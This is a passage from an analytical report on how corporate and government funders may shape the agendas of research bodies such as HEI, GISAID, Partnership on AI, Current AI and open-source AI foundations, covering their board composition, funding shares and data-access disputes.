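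In September 2025, the EPA awarded HEI $15 million over five years for its main programme. That is $3 million a year, the same as in the 1980s without adjusting for inflation. If industry keeps giving $5.3 million a year, it will supply about 64% of the two sponsors' combined funding. Environmental Protection's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011) reported a $25 million award. If that grant also ran for five years, EPA support has fallen by 40%.

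HEI's design works because its sponsors want different things, which may matter more than how evenly they split the funding. The new grant record lists "Protecting and bringing back American auto jobs" among the EPA's funding goals. This may be only an administrative label, and nothing suggests that it has changed any study. But if a future EPA and the carmakers agreed on which questions to avoid, their joint approval of board members would no longer protect the agenda.

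HEI also has little money to fall back on. It spent $2.5 million more than it received in 2024–25, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million. Only $2.1 million of this was free of donors' restrictions, enough for about seven weeks of spending. Despite these losses, it has kept working. In November 2026, the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Energy Publishes Two Investigator Reports* (2026) appeared alongside notices of a new job and a new group of fellows.

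### GISAID: free to use, on conditions

GISAID holds genetic sequences of influenza viruses, the coronavirus that causes COVID-19 and some other pathogens. Laboratories upload sequences, and scientists use them to track new variants and decide when to update vaccines. GISAID opened in 2008 as an alternative to public archives such as GenBank, from which anyone can download data anonymously.

According to GISAID's *Database Access Agreement*, the terms took 18 months to write, from December 2006 to May 2008. Peter Bogner, a former studio executive at Time Warner, led the process and consulted health authorities, influenza researchers and companies that develop medical products. Users must register under their own names. Contributors keep their rights in the data and license it only to other registered users, as a board member explained in Intellectual Property Watch's *Virus Sharing Key Against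 Next Flu Pandemic* (2016). Users may not pass sequences to unregistered colleagues or include them in patent applications. GISAID expects users to collaborate, where appropriate, with the laboratories that obtained the samples.

Malik Peiris, a virologist at the University of Hong Kong, defends these terms because field teams may work hard to collect samples from wild birds or pigs, and on other platforms someone else can publish a paper from the sequences without crediting them. He pointed out that South African scientists shared their Omicron sequences immediately, through GISAID and elsewhere, and still published important papers on them (South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*).

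GISAID's size supports this argument. By January 2026, it held data on more than 17 million coronavirus samples. Some of its critics accept that many countries submit mainly to GISAID, which leaves geographical gaps in the public archives. GISAID's terms are probably one reason countries choose it, although a database that has become the standard attracts contributors whatever its terms.

GISAID's data is much easier to inspect than its control over that data. Its legal notices come from a German association, Freunde von GISAID e.V. An April 2023 investigation in the journal *Science*, reposted as Awesome Capital's *Control issues* (2023), found that GISAID's income and spending were unclear and that its advisory groups rarely met. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much GISAID depends on any company or government.

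### Suspended accounts and lost data feeds

Complaints about GISAID's use of its power go back several years. In Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021), a dozen scientists described an opaque access process, unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. Two years later, a group at Scripps Research in California lost its data feed for about a week after publishing a paper that contradicted GISAID's claim to have shared the first coronavirus genome. GISAID blamed a technical fault and said it had never retaliated against anyone.

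In March 2023, an international group downloaded data from the Wuhan seafood market that scientists at China's disease control agency had uploaded. According to The Hindu, the group reported finding genetic material from raccoon dogs and the coronavirus in part of the market, a result that appeared to support an animal origin for the pandemic. After the Chinese scientists complained, GISAID (2023) told the group by email that it had temporarily suspended their access while it investigated a breach of its terms.

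Both sides had reasonable arguments. The agreement exists partly to let laboratories share data early without losing the chance to publish on it first, and contributors might share less if GISAID never enforced it. But the Chinese scientists had collected the samples in January 2020, and the origin of a pandemic is an urgent question. GISAID's rules gave the people who held the data some control over who else could study that question.

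The largest dispute since then concerns the data feeds GISAID gave some developers so they could analyse its whole coronavirus collection automatically. On 1 October 2025, it stopped updating the feed for Nextstrain, a free website that shows how viruses evolve. Bedford and Neher, who lead Nextstrain, wrote in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) that GISAID cited limited resources and low demand for data packages that Nextstrain had prepared. They replied that those packages were a by-product, and that one file could serve several websites using few resources.

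GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) describes four data feeds that it terminated. According to GISAID, one biologist had shared login details, one dashboard had gone long periods without updates, and another had let people download data anonymously. These would be serious breaches if GISAID's account is right. It accused the fourth developer, whose case matches Nextstrain's, of misrepresenting the dispute, but its stated reason for ending the feed was that few people downloaded the packages. It said all four had kept ordinary access. Its Compliance Board rejected an appeal over one of the dashboards, but that board is part of GISAID.

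GISAID had offered to run Nextstrain's analyses itself and return the results. Bedford and Neher objected that their methods change continually and that they wanted to keep their own analyses clearly separate from other people's. An analyst who cannot run the analysis must rely on the data custodian to do it correctly and keep doing it. In *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (February 2026), Bedford and Neher assumed that the feed would not return. Nextstrain now relies on the public archives for its regular coronavirus updates.

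Surveillance has continued in a weaker form. *COVID-19 Genomic Sequencing analysis* (Honey, 2026) was still charting variants in November 2026, using 19,109 GISAID genomes from samples collected since July. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* (2025) argues for a new database under WHO, partly because negotiators are designing a system that would exchange virus data for access to vaccines. It also warns that governments can cut off funding or block access to databases they run.

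Scientists have built an open-source alternative to GISAID called Pathoplexus. Pathoplexus (2026) announced in September that it would accept raw sequencing data. The database covers viruses such as Ebola, measles and mpox, but not influenza or the coronavirus, so it does not yet replace GISAID's main collections.

### Does open output protect the choice of what to produce?

Open output protects some choices but not others. Anyone can use the Structural Genomics Consortium's structures without asking permission, so the funders have no say over what other scientists do with them. GISAID's users do not have that freedom. A scientist who depends on a data feed may avoid an analysis that could annoy GISAID or an important contributor. Lawrence Gostin, a health law professor at Georgetown University, called this self-censorship a "chilling effect". The pressure comes from the custodian of the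 data and would exist even if no company funded it.

Openness does less to protect the choice of new work from funders' influence, because it applies only to results that already exist. Its effect on funders depends on whether they want a result. If a drug company wants a protein's structure, the no-patent rule reduces the value of getting the protein onto the list, since rivals will benefit too. But the company will still nominate the protein if it loses nothing by doing so.

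If an institute promises to publish everything, a funder that fears a result may try to influence the choice of topics instead of blocking publication. Suppose a study has a 50% chance of finding a problem that would cost a carmaker 10 in new regulation. If the carmaker could block publication, it would lose nothing by letting the study go ahead. If the institute always publishes, the study has an expected cost to the carmaker of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the carmaker should be willing to spend up to 5 to keep it off the agenda.

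HEI's publication rules are therefore only as useful as its procedure for choosing topics. That procedure has relied on a public sponsor that matches the industry's money and has opposing interests, and neither the money nor the opposition is guaranteed. An AI partnership that promised to publish every audit would face the same pressure over which models to audit. It could reduce that pressure by letting people outside the funding companies nominate audits and requiring the committee to publish its reasons for declining any nomination.

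## Partnership on AI and Current AI

Two AI organisations funded partly by companies show how these safeguards work outside health. Partnership on AI is ten years old and has lost a member in a public dispute. Current AI launched in February 2025, so most of the evidence about it concerns its founders' promises.

### Partnership on AI's board

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and Apple joined a year later. It brings companies and non-profits together to write voluntary guidance on responsible AI. According to *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), it has over 120 partner organisations, most of them from civil society. Companies make donations, while public-benefit partners pay nothing.

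The founding companies funded Partnership on AI's early years through multi-year grants, so it needed rules to show that they did not control it. It says its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, and that it treats its main corporate gifts as unearmarked. It also says its directors approve the overall research framework but do not decide the conclusions of individual projects.

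Outsiders can check the first rule. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists 18 directors, the same 18 who appear in its tax return for 2024. Nine work for companies: Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine come from universities, foundations, research institutes, the American Civil Liberties Union and the BBC. Three new directors joined in August 2025 as others' terms ended, so this count confirms the rule only until then.

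The split was less clear on an older list, Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, which names seven company employees, five people from non-profits and the chief executive. The two sides are equal only if the chief executive counts as a non-profit director and Google and DeepMind, which shared a seat under the rules, count as one.

Partnership on AI's tax return, *2024 990 form* (2026), lists 19 voting members, probably the 18 directors and the chief executive, Rebecca Finlay. If the board decides by simple majority and the other directors split evenly between companies and non-profits, the chief executive, who also has to raise money from both sides, has the deciding vote.

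Despite the equal numbers, company employees held more of the leading posts. On the 18-name list, they chaired the board (Apple), the audit committee (IBM) and the development committee (OpenAI), and Meta's director was one of two vice-chairs. This changed in 2026, when Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora of the BBC's research department as chair. The new vice-chairs are Prem Natarajan of the bank Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, who founded the AI Equity Lab. None of the three works for a founding company, although Natarajan was Amazon's director on the older list.

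The rule against deciding projects' conclusions does not cover the choice of topics, so the board can approve a research framework that leaves a subject out. The board also approves every new member, so it influences who takes part in the discussions that lead to projects.

The conflict-of-interest policy has a similar gap. Directors must disclose a financial interest to the board when it considers a "transaction or arrangement" that affects them. This would cover a contract to rent offices from a director's company, but it would not clearly cover a discussion of whether to study that company's products, which is the more likely conflict in an organisation that publishes guidance on AI.

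The tax return lists 17 of the 19 voting members as independent, and those 17 must include most of the company employees. On this form, "independent" means roughly that the organisation does not pay the director or do significant business with them. Directors whose employers fund the organisation can still qualify.

### Where Partnership on AI's money comes from

Companies supplied 53% of Partnership on AI's revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The AI industry's share is probably somewhat lower than 53%, because the partners include JPMorganChase, Mastercard and the IKEA group Ingka. The founding companies provided the original support, so the balance has moved a long way towards philanthropy.

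The rule against earmarking covers only "primary" corporate funding, so a company can still pay for a particular activity without breaking the rule as written. For example, Partnership on AI's *Announcements* lists a fund that the organisation and Microsoft launched in December 2024 to support a new AI expert group. The fund may be small and the group useful, but money for one named group is hard to describe as general support.

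Partnership on AI is more open about its funders in individual studies. The *Funding Disclosure* for one study states that Apple funds the organization and had an employee on its board when the study came out, which is more than most sponsored research discloses.

It is harder to establish whether any single company dominates, because the public tax return does not name donors. The return does give indirect evidence. American tax law requires charities of this kind to show that they have broad support, and the calculation includes gifts from any one private donor only up to 2% of the charity's total support over five years. For Partnership on AI, that limit was about $0.7 million per donor for 2020–24. The organization received $33.3 million in contributions, of which $15.0 million was above the limit.

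A donor's full contribution is the excess plus the first $0.7 million, so the total from large donors depends on how many there were. The table shows some possibilities.

| Donors above the limit | Their combined gifts | Share of all contributions | Average share per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.7 million | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | $17.1 million | 51% | 17% |
| 6 | $19.2 million | 58% | 10% |
| 10 | $22.0 million | 66% | 7% |

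Since the funders include several founding companies and large foundations, six or more large donors is a better guess than one. The calculation ignores the excess from governments and publicly supported charities, so large donors gave at least 47% of the money. An outsider cannot tell whether any of them exceeded a 25% cap like DNDi's, because an average can hide one very large donor. Publishing each donor's share, even in broad bands, would show whether any did.

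The organisation ended 2024 with net assets of $7.2 million, after spending $8.4 million that year. If companies supplied 53% of its 2024 revenue of $9.0 million, they gave about $4.8 million, and these reserves could replace all of that for about 18 months. Donors may have restricted some of the reserves, so the real period is probably shorter, but it is still far longer than the seven weeks' worth of unrestricted assets at the Health Effects Institute. Fear of losing one company should therefore affect the organisation's agenda less than the 53% figure suggests.

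Even with reserves, the organisation has to raise money every year. Its contributions rose from $5.9 million in 2023 to $8.4 million in 2024, and it went from a loss of $1.5 million to a surplus of $0.7 million.

Some of the new money comes from funders with no AI products to sell. In May 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a fund that ten American philanthropies launched in October 2025. The philanthropies, which include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network, plan to spend $500 million over five years. Partnership on AI was one of the first 12 grantees, which shared $8 million, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*. The fund also planned a $10 million open call for the summer of 2026.

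The effect on Partnership on AI's independence is modest. If all $500,000 arrived in one year and the 2024 figures otherwise held, companies' share of its funding would fall from 53% to 50%. Lowering that share to 40% would take about $3 million a year in new philanthropic money.

### Access Now's resignation

The human rights organisation Access Now joined Partnership on AI in 2019 and resigned in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" and that it had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes. Members' views also differed so widely that the joint publications were of little use to Access Now, which wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technology that enables mass surveillance.

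Terah Lyons, then the organisation's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. Lyons cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a competition to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) as an example of progress, but declined to name the companies involved in the organisation's work on fairness. On facial recognition, Partnership on AI had published an educational resource but taken no position. Lyons said the organisation decides case by case where it can have the most effect.

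Access Now did not accuse any company of blocking a project. Part of its disagreement with the Partnership was there from the start. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, Access Now called ethical principles only a first step and asked for binding safeguards. The Partnership writes voluntary guidance, so it was always likely to disappoint Access Now.

The Partnership on AI's silence on facial recognition affected its members unequally. Amazon and Microsoft, both founders with board seats, were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while members such as the ACLU were campaigning to ban it. If an organisation needs broad agreement to take a position, sellers and opponents can each block one, but the sellers can keep selling while it stays silent. The requirement can therefore favour whichever side prefers things as they are, even though it applies equally to both.

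Partnership on AI did oppose the use of algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. These algorithms probably mattered less to its founders' businesses than facial recognition. The contrast is consistent with agenda capture, but two subjects are too few to establish a pattern, and the members may have found it easier to agree about pretrial algorithms.

The clearer gap was in work on market power. Lyons told VentureBeat that the organisation had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies and had no steering committee on the subject. A week earlier, a US House committee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies, and all four had people on Partnership on AI's board. Partnership on AI did have a related initiative on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely. Its 2025 annual report describes publications on work,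 media, inclusion and policy, but none of them is about market power.

This is the kind of neglected issue that Bachrach and Baratz thought a researcher could observe. It plausibly fits a mission to make AI benefit society, and it is awkward for the largest funders. But an organisation with 28 employees cannot cover every subject, and it might reasonably leave this one to groups that already specialise in it. Its internal records of declined proposals would help show whether the omission reflects funders' interests or limited capacity.

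Access Now may not have been the only rights group to leave. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020. None of the three is among the partners thanked in the 2025 annual report, though the ACLU and the research institute Data & Society are. If the three did leave, it may have been for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of staff time. Comparing the partner lists year by year and asking former partners why they left would be an easy way to learn whether critics are leaving at a higher rate than other partners.

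### The synthetic media study

Interviews with participants in Partnership on AI's work provide some evidence from inside. Leibowicz studied two of its projects on synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has generated or substantially altered. One was the deepfake competition, which Facebook ran and Partnership on AI helped govern. The other was a voluntary framework covering disclosure, consent and harmful uses.

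Leibowicz leads Partnership on AI's work on media integrity and worked on both projects, although the study appeared under an Oxford affiliation. This gave Leibowicz unusual access, but interviewees may have softened their criticism of an organisation when speaking to one of its managers. Several people declined to take part because of constraints from their employers. The 13 participants from the projects included seven from industry, three from media and three from civil society, and Leibowicz added ten government officials to bring in more critical voices.

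The most direct comment on independence came from a civil society participant, who thought the organisation was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy". The participant also thought that there was just enough distance between the two, and that the organisation would lose its reason to exist if it did too much for industry. This is a plausible limit on capture, because a company gains little from funding a body that nobody else trusts, so a funder who values the body's reputation has a reason not to push too hard.

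Participants were less positive about whether the rules changed anything. An industry interviewee thought voluntary commitments did not motivate action, though they revealed the motives of those who signed up. Another valued them as a first step towards agreement that legislators could build on. Many interviewees stressed that voluntary guidance could not replace regulation. These views partly support Access Now's complaint, and some came from people with no reason to side with Access Now.

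The deepfake competition also shows how a funder's project can enter a partnership's agenda without any pressure. Detecting fake videos on Facebook's platforms was in both the company's commercial interest and the public interest. The study does not show what the staff would have worked on if Facebook had not proposed the competition. It was not designed to look for projects that nobody proposed, so it cannot rule out self-censorship or framing.

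### Three tests for Partnership on AI

It is hard to judge whether the Partnership on AI's work matches its mission, because the mission, to advance positive outcomes for people and society, covers almost anything. One 2025 publication describes how companies' transparency reports omit the effects of AI on workers. That topic is at least mildly awkward for funders, which is some evidence against agenda capture. The lack of work on market power is weak evidence of capture.

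There is no well-documented case of Partnership on AI making a decision that one of its main funders opposed. Its position on pretrial algorithms is not an example, because no major funder is known to have objected. The organisation rarely says which members contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders cannot see who argued for what. Publishing members' written comments on draft guidance, with the staff's replies, would provide this evidence at little cost.

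There is also no public record of a commitment that survived a funder's objection. The board kept its equal split as it grew from 12 directors to 18, which is some evidence that the companies accept it. CEPI had a public dispute with a company over its access policy, but this organisation has had no such dispute, so nobody knows what would happen if the companies stopped accepting the split.

Partnership on AI says its partners contribute together to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. Nothing in the public record contradicts this, but companies that shared a preference would not need to dictate individually. The evidence is consistent with an organisation that no company controls but that avoids the subjects its company members would most dislike, and also with one that picks subjects on which its guidance might be adopted.

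In October 2025, the organisation created the SAIGE Council, an expert advisory body meant to support its "excellence and independence". The council could help if it comments on the research framework before the board approves it, since topics are dropped at that stage. Its advice would carry more weight, and outsiders could check it, if the organisation published it along with the board's reasons for rejecting any of it.

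### Current AI's $400 million

Current AI's founders described the same $400 million in different ways. The MacArthur Foundation's launch statement called it an investment by governments, philanthropies and companies. Kahn reported an "initial endowment" and a goal of raising $2.5 billion over five years. In July 2026, Stanciuc described the $400 million as "committed". The three terms imply different amounts of spending and leave funders with different amounts of power. The table compares them, assuming that an endowment would spend 4% of its value each year.

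| What the $400 million might be | Spending per year | What a funder could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| An endowment, already paid and invested | $16 million | New gifts only |
| Cash, already paid and spent over five years | $80 million | New gifts only |
| Pledges, paid in equal parts over five years | $80 million | Every payment not yet made |

A binding contract would reduce the power described in the last row. The launch statement does not give a payment schedule, an amount for each funder or the sum already received, and it does not separate cash from in-kind support. A company might value its donated computing time at the list price of $50 million when the partnership could have bought the same amount elsewhere for $30 million. The headline figure would then overstate the partnership's gain, and the time would be usable only on that company's machines.

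Current AI's $2.5 billion goal keeps it dependent on funders even if every existing pledge is safe. Seventeen months after the launch, 28% of the way through the five-year period, the reported total was still $400 million, or 16% of the target. To raise the remaining $2.1 billion, Current AI has to persuade new funders and ask existing ones for more, and its staff will know what those funders prefer.

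Government support is also vague. The launch statement lists nine countries as partners, including Germany, Kenya and Chile. It says the governments other than France are committed to supporting the partnership and inclusive AI development, but does not say that each will pay. Companies such as Hugging Face and Instacart are listed as "supporters", which Kahn took as a sign that they had committed less money than the core partners.

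### Who would decide at Current AI

Google and Salesforce are two of Current AI's seven core partners. The others are the French government, the AI Collaborative (part of the Omidyar Network) and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. If all seven had given equal amounts, each would have supplied 14% of the total, and the two companies together 29%. Those shares would be within a 25% cap on any one funder but would exceed a 25% cap on any one sector. The real shares could be very different.

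The title "core partner" does not show whether a funder has a board seat, a vote or a veto. Kahn described Current AI as a foundation that would make grants, and Stanciuc described it as a non-profit, but neither description shows who appoints or can remove the directors. The launch statement does not cover the board, voting rules, conflicts of interest or how grants are chosen. To assess funders' influence, outsiders would need the statutes, the conflict-of-interest policy, a list of cash and in-kind contributions, and a list of grants that names who selected each one.

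The plans give some evidence about the agenda. Current AI's three areas are data, openness and accountability. Martin Tisné, its founder, told Kahn that AI could either concentrate power in a few firms with proprietary models or spread it through open ones. He criticised that concentration at the launch even though Google was among the funders. But stated aims place no burden on a funder until they lead to grants.

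Tisné also thought that a lack of data, rather than computing power, was holding back public projects, and he expected to support smaller models for specific uses. If so, a cloud company would have less influence over the partnership. Current AI's later plan to build a public alternative to the large companies' models could change this, because it might need far more computing power, depending on the size of the models, and Google is one of the companies that could supply it.

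Governments that fund partnerships have interests of their own, as companies do. In the launch statement, President Emmanuel Macron said he expected Current AI to help develop AI "ecosystems in France and Europe". Tisné was France's special envoy for public interest AI at the summit where the partnership began. A French start-up that builds open models may be an excellent choice for a grant, but a partnership that is also meant to serve Kenya and Chile needs a way to show that it did not choose the start-up because it is French.

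Some of Current AI's backers are also likely grant applicants. Its launch supporters include the AI companies Hugging Face, Pleias and Sakana AI, and the head of the French AI company Mistral endorsed it. Any of these companies could apply for money to build open tools. A conflict-of-interest policy that covers only donors' influence over audits would not address the simpler problem of supporters receiving grants.

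None of the three tests gives a result for Current AI yet. Judging whether its work fits its mission would require a list of its grants and perhaps of the applications it rejected. Its first decision against a funder's interest might be an audit of a Google model or a grant to a direct competitor. Only a dispute would test whether commitments are kept, and no dispute with a funder has become public. There is too little evidence to judge either way, which is normal for an organisation of its age.

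The two organisations also share people and funders. Tisné sat on Partnership on AI's board while founding Current AI. Google helped found Partnership on AI and is a core partner of Current AI. The Ford and MacArthur foundations support Current AI and Humanity AI, and both have funded Partnership on AI. Shared funders can spread good practice, and these foundations have no AI models to protect. But if one of them changed its priorities, all three organisations could lose some of the funding that offsets company money at once.

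## Open-source foundations and data commons for AI

At Partnership on AI, a company influences the work through a board seat or a gift. In open-source software, it can also pay its own employees to do the work, and that influence doesn't appear in any list of directors or donors.

### Boards sell seats, but maintainers choose the code

Anyone may copy an open-source program and propose a change to it. A small group of maintainers decides which proposals enter the official version. Each accepted set of changes is called a commit. Maintainers usually earn their position by contributing for a long time, so people whose employers pay them to contribute have an advantage. Authority can also come from reputation. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, long had the final say over it as its "Benevolent Dictator for Life".

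A foundation usually handles money, trademarks and events, and leaves the code to the maintainers. The OpenSearch Software Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* is a typical example from the Linux Foundation, which hosts many such projects. Companies join a fund whose governing board raises and spends money to support a separate technical project. The board can amend the fund's charter only with the Linux Foundation's approval.

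This split stops a company from using its membership fee to buy changes to the code, but it does not limit what the company can do through the programmers it employs. Suppose a project has ten full-time programmers, and one company employs seven of them. If the company assigns all seven to making the software faster on its own servers, that work will get done first. A hospital that needs the software to run on old computers may find that nobody has time to review its proposal, even though the company has not voted on anything or turned the hospital down.

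### PyTorch before and after its foundation

PyTorch, a free toolkit for building and training neural networks, is the best-studied case in AI. Meta developed it, released it publicly in 2017, and transferred it to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation in September 2022. Because the software was already free to use, the transfer changed who controlled its development without affecting access. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, used this change to study how control affects other companies' willingness to contribute.

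They collected the records of 4,138 people who contributed code between April 2020 and September 2023, and identified employers from email addresses and online profiles. Meta employees were about a third of these contributors but made more than 70% of the commits. The table compares some companies' commits with their seats on the foundation's board.

| Company | Commits, April 2020 to September 2023 | Joined the board |
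|---|---|---|
| Meta | 52,851 | September 2022 |
| NVIDIA | 4,028 | September 2022 |
| Quansight | 3,703 | No seat |
| Google | 1,614 | September 2022 |
| Intel | 1,058 | October 2023 |
| Apple | 236 | No seat |
| IBM | 171 | July 2023 |
| Graphcore | 24 | September 2023 |
| Hugging Face | 12 | August 2023 |

Board seats are a poor guide to who writes PyTorch. Quansight, a data science company, made about 300 times as many commits as Hugging Face, which has a seat. The comparison is rough because commits range from spelling corrections to redesigns of whole components. Hugging Face maintains a popular library that runs on PyTorch, so it has a large stake in decisions about PyTorch despite making far fewer commits.

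After the handover, participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher. Meta's participation rose at first and then dropped sharply, so the net gain was small. Over the project's history to 2024, Meta made 71% of the commits and other companies made 18%. At those shares, a 25% rise in other companies' commits would increase the total by about 4.5%, and a fall of only about 6% in Meta's commits would cancel that gain.

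Only chip makers kept contributing more. Yue and Nagle attribute this to a risk economists call "hold-up". A chip maker could spend years making PyTorch run well on its chips, and Meta could then have dropped support for them. Companies that only build applications with PyTorch had less to fear because they depend on its public commands, which are unlikely to change much. The Linux Foundation told the researchers that companies brought questions about chip support to the board.

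The timing allows for another explanation. Yue and Nagle's "after" period begins in October 2022, and ChatGPT's release the following month gave chip makers a strong new reason to support the most popular AI toolkit, whoever governed it. They compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, Google's rival toolkit, whose governance did not change. This comparison removes the effect of the AI boom only if the boom affected both toolkits equally, which is doubtful because researchers increasingly preferred PyTorch. Nagle's laboratory also receives funding from the Linux Foundation, although Yue and Nagle state that the foundation had no role in the study.

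After Meta moved PyTorch to a foundation, several companies could vote on the foundation's strategy, but only Meta employees could give final approval to code changes. This was because PyTorch's public code was a copy of a version inside Meta. The arrangement was still in place in July 2024, almost two years after the handover.

In open-source AI, one company commonly does most of the work on a project. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) examined TensorFlow, Hugging Face's Transformers library and PyTorch before its handover, and found that the host company made about 80% of the commits in each.

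Losing a main sponsor can be less damaging than these shares suggest. In August 2020, Mozilla abruptly stopped supporting Rust, a programming language it had incubated. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) estimates that weekly commits across Rust's wider ecosystem immediately fell by 9%, and that their trend fell by 0.6 percentage points. Many other companies used Rust, and several of them set up a foundation for it within months. A project that only its sponsor uses would probably suffer more.

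### Who decides in open language-model projects

Language models are harder to build jointly than ordinary software because training one requires a large amount of computing power at once. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that release their models for others to use. They found five kinds of organisation. In some projects a single company makes the decisions, as Meta does for its Llama models. Others belong to one research institute, or to several working under a joint grant. The other two kinds are grassroots communities, one sponsored by a non-profit and the other by a company.

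The BigScience workshop, which produced the model BLOOM, was a company-sponsored community. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations joined its working groups, and the French government subsidised time on a public supercomputer. Volunteers could propose ideas freely, but any idea that required a training run had to go through Hugging Face, the coordinating company, which alone dealt with the people who ran the supercomputer. Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the final say on decisions, and between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the project full time.

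Donors can also influence institutes that formally control their own projects. Linåker and colleagues say partners and donors have "soft power" over such institutes, including Ai2 in the United States and AI Singapore, because the institutes rely heavily on their support. They do not measure this influence or trace it to a particular decision.

The study is limited as evidence about capture because the researchers interviewed developers but not users or rejected applicants. They also chose active, successful projects, so a project that ended after a dispute with its sponsor would not appear. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, which is also in the sample. The researchers were struck by how little the developers said about safety, although this may reflect the interview questions.

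### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 to host shared software for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), it began with three donated projects. Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Block, a payments company, gave goose, an open-source agent. OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a format for telling coding agents how a project works. OpenAI (2025) described the foundation's purpose as "neutral stewardship".

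Eight companies hold the Agentic AI Foundation's top membership tier, Platinum: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has a guaranteed board seat. The limit is eight, so no other company can now buy one. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reported 146 members in February 2026. The table combines membership counts from It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support* and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) with the list prices for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. It assumes that every member pays full price for a year.

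| Tier | Members, February 2026 | Fee per member | Total fees | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 | $350,000 | $2.8 million | 8 |
| Gold | 36 | $200,000 | $7.2 million | 1, by election |
| Silver | 102 | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | $0.5 million to $7.7 million | None guaranteed |

Gold members together pay more than twice as much as Platinum members but share one seat, while the Platinum companies supply 16% to 27% of the fees and hold eight. No single company pays more than about 3% of the total, so the foundation would easily meet DNDi's 25% cap. The real concentration is in seats, which the cap would not address. Five of the eight Platinum companies sell access to their own AI models, and together they have a majority of these nine votes.

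Non-profits, universities and governments can join the Agentic AI Foundation free as Associate members, but they cannot vote. In October 2026, the foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) announced that the Gates Foundation had joined as a Gold member, which lets it nominate a candidate for the shared board seat. Few patient groups or small charities could pay $200,000 for the same right. Partnership on AI, by contrast, reserves half its board seats for people from outside industry.

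The Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee has more influence than the board over which software the foundation adopts. It sets the requirements for new projects, reviews proposals, and has one representative from each Platinum company. The foundation lists an Anthropic employee as its chair and a Microsoft employee as co-chair. Each donated project is to have its own rules for accepting code. Money and technology are less separate than at OpenSearch or PyTorch, because Platinum membership includes both a board seat and a place on the committee that chooses projects. An earlier version of the foundation's *Members* page listed "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects" among Platinum's benefits. The foundation now describes this benefit as "direct input" and no longer mentions the budget.

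In October 2026 the foundation accepted four more projects, bringing the total to ten, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). One of them, Open Responses, came from OpenAI and draws on the interface that OpenAI's customers already use. Sharing the standard is a real concession because it makes it easier for those customers to switch to a rival, but it also means that rivals adapt their products to a design OpenAI chose. The technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch, so an outsider could check who argued for the project and whether OpenAI's representative took part in the decision.

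The foundation has already helped competitors work together. In January 2026 it released an extension to the Model Context Protocol that lets tools display interactive charts and forms inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it jointly, and both ChatGPT and Claude support it. Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, credits neutral governance for the collaboration. That is a participant's view, but the two companies had little reason to build on a standard that either could change alone.

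It would be unfair to call all this agenda capture. The foundation's stated purpose is to advance the adoption of open AI software, and the Linux Foundation is a business association under American tax law, not a charity. Companies that run it for its members' benefit are doing what they said they would. The problem arises if a government or charity treats the foundation's list of projects as a list of what the public needs. For instance, a standard for moving a user's whole history from one AI assistant to another might help the public but lead the largest members to lose customers. An Associate member could propose a working group on it, but Platinum companies would decide whether to adopt the result.

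### Common Crawl and the publishers

Common Crawl, an American non-profit founded in 2007, copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download the archive. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, counts it among the open resources available since AI's early days. Filtered text from Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

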